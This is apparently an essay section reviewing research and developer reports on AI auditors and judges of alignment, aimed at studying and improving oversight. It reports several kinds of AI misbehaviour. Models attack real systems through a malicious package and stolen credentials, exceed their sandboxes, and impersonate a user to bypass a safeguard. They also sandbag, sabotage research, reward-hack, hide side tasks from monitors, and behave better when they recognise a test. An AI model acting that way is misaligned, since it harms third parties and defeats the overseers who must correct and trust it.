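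Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true rate. The same teams couldn't repeat the audit once they knew the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit.

Researchers can run an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Even that rate may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this model while developing them. The agents relied heavily on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data.

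Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts to identify them. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous flaws: deliberately doing poor research, and writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

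In AuditBench, the agent also had trouble with the rigged programs. One tool showed that the model's internal activity concerned the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and often missed the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found several such cases, in which a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use.

The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their flaws from invented documents, which are also plain text. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation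 by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools made the agent perform worse. One altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor can fail by accepting a model's confessions too readily.

Newer tools improve on these results, but unevenly. An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that a tool for describing internal activity in words helped agents find the root cause of the Marks model's misbehaviour. They did this without access to its training data, which earlier agents had needed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned a reconstruction of the same model, whose answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases with their tool and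 two without it. The answers never mentioned the objective behind all the biases, which was to please reward models.

### Whether the auditor's family matters

Few audits test auditors of different lineages on the same models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) did so with modified versions of OpenAI's GPT models. AI companies let customers train copies of their models further, and a malicious customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful versions and five harmless ones. The auditor could inspect the training data and question the model before and after this training, and then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

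At a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless versions, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the harmful versions in 20.3% of audits. OpenAI's o3, which shares a developer with the audited models, detected them in 16.6%. The competitor's model did better, as opponents of premise 6 would expect, but the gap was only about six audits in 160, and Claude was also better at using patterns in the training data to provoke the harmful behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, also from a different developer, did not match Claude either. A capable auditor from the same developer may therefore be more useful than a weaker one from outside.

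Tools and repetition mattered much more than model family. Claude's detection rate rose from 20.3% to 56.2% with a fuller set of tools. With the original tools, it rose to 50.7% when another Claude agent reviewed ten separate audits and made the final decision. All ten audits came from the same model, which could find evidence on one attempt that it had missed on another, so the improvement did not require auditors from different model families.

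This comparison does not test premise 3's most worrying case, in which one cause produces the flaw and hides it from the judge. The customer's training changed the audited model after OpenAI built it, so o3 had no reason to share the flaw. AuditBench has a similar limitation. Its auditor and audited models have different base models, but they are related through data, because Claude models wrote the training conversations and documents. Sheshadri and colleagues did not vary the auditor's family, so their results do not show whether this connection helped or hurt.

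Shenoy, Yang and colleagues came closer to testing a shared flaw. They plant a different known flaw in each of many copies of one base model, then train a single small add-on to make every copy describe its own flaw. They then attach the add-on to a suspect model descended from the same base. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, about the same as the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for the best earlier tool. A close relationship between the add-on and the audited model is useful here because the add-on depends on how that model family represents its own behaviour.

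The relationship can also make a flaw harder to detect. In a further experiment, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested two flaws: giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers, and writing the rigged programs described above. The model described the flaw in 22–26% of its answers when they planted it after training the add-on, but in only 8–10% when the base model already had the flaw during that training.

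This is direct but limited support for premise 3. The experiment covered only two flaws, and the add-on makes a model report on itself, whereas an AI judge assesses another model. A stronger test would plant the same flaw in an AI auditor and in half of the models it audits. If the auditor missed that flaw more often than an unmodified copy did, but found other flaws equally well, sharing the flaw would be the likely reason.

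### Whether people are better judges

Human auditors can also misjudge models, which matters because arguments against using AI judges of alignment usually assume that people would do better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do in tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team spent 160 person-hours investigating the models and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

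In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Showing a sandbagging model one correct answer restored its full performance on that test. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team classified two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger. The add-on from Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later produced a modest signal: sandbagging models claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag.

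Human judgment added much more in an audit at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts and wrote reports on the models. Its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who does similar audits before real releases then read some of the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

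The agent's summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its final reports left out two of the three saboteurs. Averages can hide such evidence. On a ten-point scale, if 2,000 transcripts scored 2 and ten more scored 10, the ten would raise the average by only 0.04. A developer could fix much of this by having a person or another AI judge read the worst transcripts instead of relying on the overall report. The agent's scores would also have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than the harmless versions.

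A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert carry out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. Auditors had to decide whether the record of each experiment was honest and identify anything wrong with it. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per record. They could run experiments and use AI assistants, and they received two AI-written audits to start from. The AI auditors did not receive these audits and could not run experiments.

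The human auditors' ratings would rank a random sabotaged record as more suspicious than a random honest one 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The figure was 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. The human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for Fable and 26% for Astra. With so few experiments, the differences between the human auditors and these models could be due to chance. At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones. If 10% of records were sabotaged, a record that one of these auditors passed would still have about a 7% chance of being sabotaged.

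| What auditors had to find | Human teams | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marks model's hidden objective | Three of four teams succeeded | 13% of single runs, 42% when combined | Not compared |
| Three saboteurs among five models | Not compared | One saboteur exposed | All five models classified correctly |
| Faults in sabotaged research | Not compared | Up to 32% fully identified | 17% fully identified |

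None of these experiments compares all three arrangements, and the last concerns research records instead of models, so they don't support a general ranking of people above AI auditors. The case for using both is stronger. In the study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, people fully identified one fault that no AI auditor found even in part, while GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person found. Even with everyone's reports combined, 13 of the 33 faults were not fully identified.

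Training can also make models' mistakes harder for people to catch, because the mistakes that survive it may mostly be ones that reviewers miss, as an earlier section described. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training small models with rewards designed to predict human approval. In one version of the experiment, people who had three minutes to judge answers about a long text accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. On programming tasks, where they had ten minutes, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy.

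The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. The researchers' automatic reward for programming, which checked only the two simplest tests, correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than the correct verdicts did (0.49). Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63. An AI judge trained to imitate people's verdicts would probably learn the same weakness, and adding a human reviewer would not remove it.

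The models in that experiment are now old, and three or ten minutes is very little time. But the auditors in the 2026 sabotage study had 90 minutes, better tools and AI help, and still missed most of the faults.

AI help can also make human review less independent. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), 71 people audited generative AI with help from AI agents. They often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes, which may have been reasonable where the agents were right. But when a developer reports both an AI verdict and a human one, the human verdict may add little evidence. Auditors could keep their verdicts separate by recording their own view before seeing the AI's.

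### What planted flaws leave out

Auditors search differently when they know there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and Shenoy, Zang and colleagues told their auditors that half of the records were sabotaged. They calculate that if only 1% were sabotaged, about 98% of the records their human auditors flagged would be false alarms. With that many false alarms, a developer might start to ignore the flags.

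The best audit arrangement that Egler and colleagues tested supports a decision to block a model much better than a decision to release one. It detected 56.2% of harmful models with a 1% false alarm rate. If 10% of models are harmful, a model that fails this audit has about an 86% chance of being harmful. A model that passes still has a 4.7% chance, so a pass only roughly halves the risk.

The known answers are not always reliable either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their documented flaws. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who doesn't report a flaw that the model rarely shows may not be making much of a mistake.

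Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Wen and colleagues used a probe that detected deliberately planted programming flaws almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the same method did no better than chance on the misleading programs that their own training had unintentionally produced.

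How researchers plant a flaw can affect the audit in less predictable ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied medical models with planted biases. A tool that reads internal activity revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational ability, but more about a racial bias in models that were more accurate in their own field. Planted flaws are not always easier to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues designed theirs to defeat the auditors, and they think accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect.

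The largest gap is the lack of tests on models that actively try to deceive their auditors. AuditBench models learned not to confess, but they did not plan how to get through an audit. The Anthropic saboteurs did not hide their sabotage, and one wrote openly about a hidden goal in its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues leave evaluation-aware saboteurs to future work.

In the study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, the human saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch before seeing any results, and these ratings predicted the auditors' success moderately well. No human or AI auditor identified any of the planted faults, even partially, in the two attacks rated hardest to catch, although the auditors were no less suspicious of those records in general. If a scheming model could make similar predictions, it could choose only attacks that auditors were likely to miss, and their average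 success rate would greatly overstate the protection they provide.

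## How AI judges are used in assessing released models

When a developer assesses a new model for release, nobody has planted a flaw in it, so the auditors' findings can't be checked against a known answer. The developer has to judge the model from the test results, and AI models now do much of the testing. People and AI models divided the work of assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

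### Who did what for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes a broad automated audit. People wrote most of its roughly 2,100 scenarios. In each session, an AI investigator plays out a scenario with the model under test. The investigator writes the instructions, plays the user, invents tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Some sessions use real software on isolated computers, and a few continue actual work sessions from inside Anthropic. An AI judge then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or acting without a required approval. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared.

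| Step | What people did | What AI models did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scenarios | Wrote most of them | Filled in the details during each session |
| Playing the user | Nothing | Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards |
| Scoring the transcripts | Experts read hundreds | Claude Mythos 5 scored them |
| Checking training for cheating | Reviewed some episodes by hand | Claude Opus 4.8 screened samples from the whole of training |
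| Examining internal activity | Reviewed the findings | Claude models searched suspicious transcripts and grouped what they found |
| Reviewing the draft report | Replied to the review | Claude Mythos 5 |

Every AI model in the table is a Claude model, and the main judge was the tested model's immediate predecessor. This resembles the programme in which each agent assesses its successor, except that people wrote the scenarios, read some of the evidence and made the final decision.

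Mythos 5 was an awkward choice of judge. Later that month, Anthropic reported that it stood out among the company's models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on with the task. Mythos 5 had to score its successor for nearly the same fault, motivated reasoning. There is no sign that this distorted the scores, and the judge did not simply favour itself, since the audit rated Mythos 5 as worse behaved than Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. But an audit whose investigators and judge all come from one model family can't rule out a fault that the whole family misses.

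Anthropic tests whether its models are more lenient towards Claude. It gives a model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, labelled as Claude's in one condition and as another leading model's in the other, and compares the scores. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of about 0.1 points out of 10. This bias is too small to change many verdicts, and it matters more for audits in which Mythos 5.1 is the judge than for this one. The test also measures only the effect of the label. A judge that overlooks a fault because it shares that fault would give both versions the same lenient score.

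Anthropic considers the audit scores useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 overall and better than Mythos 5. Such comparisons can reveal a decline from one release to the next, but not an error that inflates every Claude model's score equally.

The audit is also too small to find rare behaviour reliably. A model that does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of doing it at all in 4,100 sessions, and the judge would still have to detect it. Anthropic accepts that it could not feasibly run enough sessions to measure behaviour this rare.

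People found one of the more worrying problems by reading training episodes while the model was still in training. Some computer tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing one. The model then began guessing passwords in other tasks too. In a later test with a login screen, every Claude model that Anthropic tried guessed at credentials every time. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had tested these tasks on older AI models beforehand, but those models weren't capable enough to find the tricks. They missed them more because they lacked ability than because they belonged to the same model family. Weaker models found more of the tricks once Anthropic gave them more computing time and better instructions.

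The developer then has to combine all the evidence into one rating. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 as "low" after considering outside testers' findings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such ratings are still "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call. He thinks most of these calls are good, though, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. AI judges supply much of the evidence, but the company does the final weighing, which Carlsmith considers partly conceptual.

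### A model reviews its developer's report

Before publishing the alignment assessment, Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft with the company's internal discussions. The model could read many of Anthropic's Slack channels and use other AI agents to check details. It called the draft "unusually candid" and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data.

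The review's reservations were about what Anthropic had left out. The draft described one incident in detail but covered two similar observations, which staff had internally grouped with it, only in aggregate. The draft's list of the audit's blind spots also omitted some gaps that staff knew about. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that it found them less concerning than the reported incident.

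The review was a useful check on whether the draft matched what staff knew, but it was not an independent opinion on Mythos 5.1, because the reviewing model had also been the audit's investigator and judge. If it had missed something in those roles and staff had not noticed, the internal discussions would not have mentioned it.

### What an earlier audit missed

Mythos 5 had itself passed an automated assessment. At release, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In a June 2026 correction to the system card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low".

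The company later discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. According to Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet during a cybersecurity exercise. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

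The audit gave no warning because it never included an exercise like this one, with conflicting signs of whether the setting was real and no solution within the permitted scope. The runs behind this and similar incidents also lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic lists very long tasks among the audit's weak points. A judge of a different lineage, reading the same audit transcripts, would probably have found nothing either. The fault was easy to find with the right test. When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

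Even with the right transcript, an AI judge could be wrong. Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the incidents. One kind, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that nobody was being harmed. Another kind, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

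People had made the same mistake. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased, and it regretted relying only on what Claude said it believed. Meanwhile, researchers had edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

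Anthropic also gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. The long chain of earlier reasoning seems to have misled the original, and it also misled the monitor. In this case, hiding that reasoning from the judge might have helped more than using a judge from another developer.

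### What outsiders found

Outside testers found some of the behaviour that Anthropic's audits had missed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute came across Mythos 5's sustained attacks on real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skills. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

Another outside partner tested Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. The model worked in a sealed environment but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity, partly because neither model tried to hide what it had done.

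In both cases the outsiders had built a different test environment, which may have mattered more than who read the transcripts. AISI had left internet access on, and the partner's environment had a hole. This fits Dietrich and List's argument that new evidence can make up for misleading evidence but new jurors cannot.

Developers have also tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. In such an exchange, a competitor uses its own tests as well as its own judges, so if a new problem is found, the result doesn't show whether the tests or the judges led to its discovery.

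Outside checks also differ in what they cover. Before Mythos 5.2 was released in November, METR (2026) evaluated how well it could do AI research, but not whether it was aligned. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. UK AISI, by contrast, has tested three Anthropic models for misalignment. It describes such tests as nascent, because they have to establish what a model will do, which is much harder than establishing what it can do. In tests of four leading models, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models often refused to take part. A refusal does no damage, but it leaves the tester without evidence of how the model would have behaved if it had agreed.

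In 2025, METR, an outside organization, and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using some evidence that the report did not include. Anthropic says that both endorsed its overall estimate of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. METR has also agreed to independently investigate the cybersecurity incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information.

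These cases can't show how often judges pass a misaligned model, because they include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed. A flaw that the audit, the monitors, the staff and the outside testers all missed would not be among them.

### Petri and fixes made by AI researchers

Petri is an open-source tool for running similar audits. A researcher writes a short instruction naming a behaviour to look for. An AI auditor then invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and an AI judge scores the conversation. If the auditor tries to get harmful help, for example, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete assistance scores 8 to 10.

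*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used Petri to check the work of AI agents doing alignment research. Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small model from another developer. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. It repeated this process for up to two days.

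For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These methods also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Petri then detected less misbehaviour for almost every fault and conversation length.

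Several parts of this process did not depend on Claude. Many of the benchmarks came from other research groups, people inspected examples from each benchmark before using it, and fixed rules did some of the scoring. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the main experiment. Claude models did most of the remaining work. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the training methods, approved the code and looked for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both Petri's auditor and its judge. The audited models came from other developers, but the judge was still assessing fixes designed by another Claude model.

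Petri did show differences that the benchmarks did not. In a variation on the experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents devise more unusual methods for two of the faults. On the benchmarks, these did at least as well as the earlier methods, but in the Petri audits they were much better at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. Because the correct answer isn't known, nobody can say whether Petri or the benchmarks were more accurate.

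The study also counted cheating by the AI research agents. Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The count includes only cases that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

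The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers, but the agents had an advantage. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to help align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

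This is weaker confirmation than in the main experiment, where the agents worked to improve benchmark scores and Petri provided a separate test. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the winning attempt may be one that the judge overrates. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. An AI researcher has no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

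### When the model recognises the test

All these judges, human and AI, depend on the model behaving in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. Recent Claude models increasingly recognise when they are being audited. cheema reports that this recognition seems to have influenced a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures also came from AI judges, which interpreted readings of the models' internal activity.

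The transcript alone may not show that a model is treating a conversation as a test. In one of the Mythos 5.1 audits, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It handled the conversation well, repeatedly encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but Anthropic found that the model's internal activity represented the conversation as a graded exercise.

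Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic found cases in which a model seemed to think its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Discounting all good behaviour by a fixed amount would therefore not correct the results.

Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so the exact figures are tentative. They suggest that a newer model's good results may depend much more than an older model's on signs that it is being tested.

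In the same work, an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader had been right.

Human evaluators have sometimes decided they could not give a verdict. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

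Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring models during real work. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Fable 5.1 inside the company found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. In one case, an AI assistant refused to post a review without the user's direct instruction, so Fable 5.1 started another assistant and introduced itself as the user. A separate safeguard blocked the attempt. But this monitoring finds a problem only after people have started using the model, and it too relies on a judge that the model might deceive. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than any other model at hiding a forbidden side task from an AI monitor.
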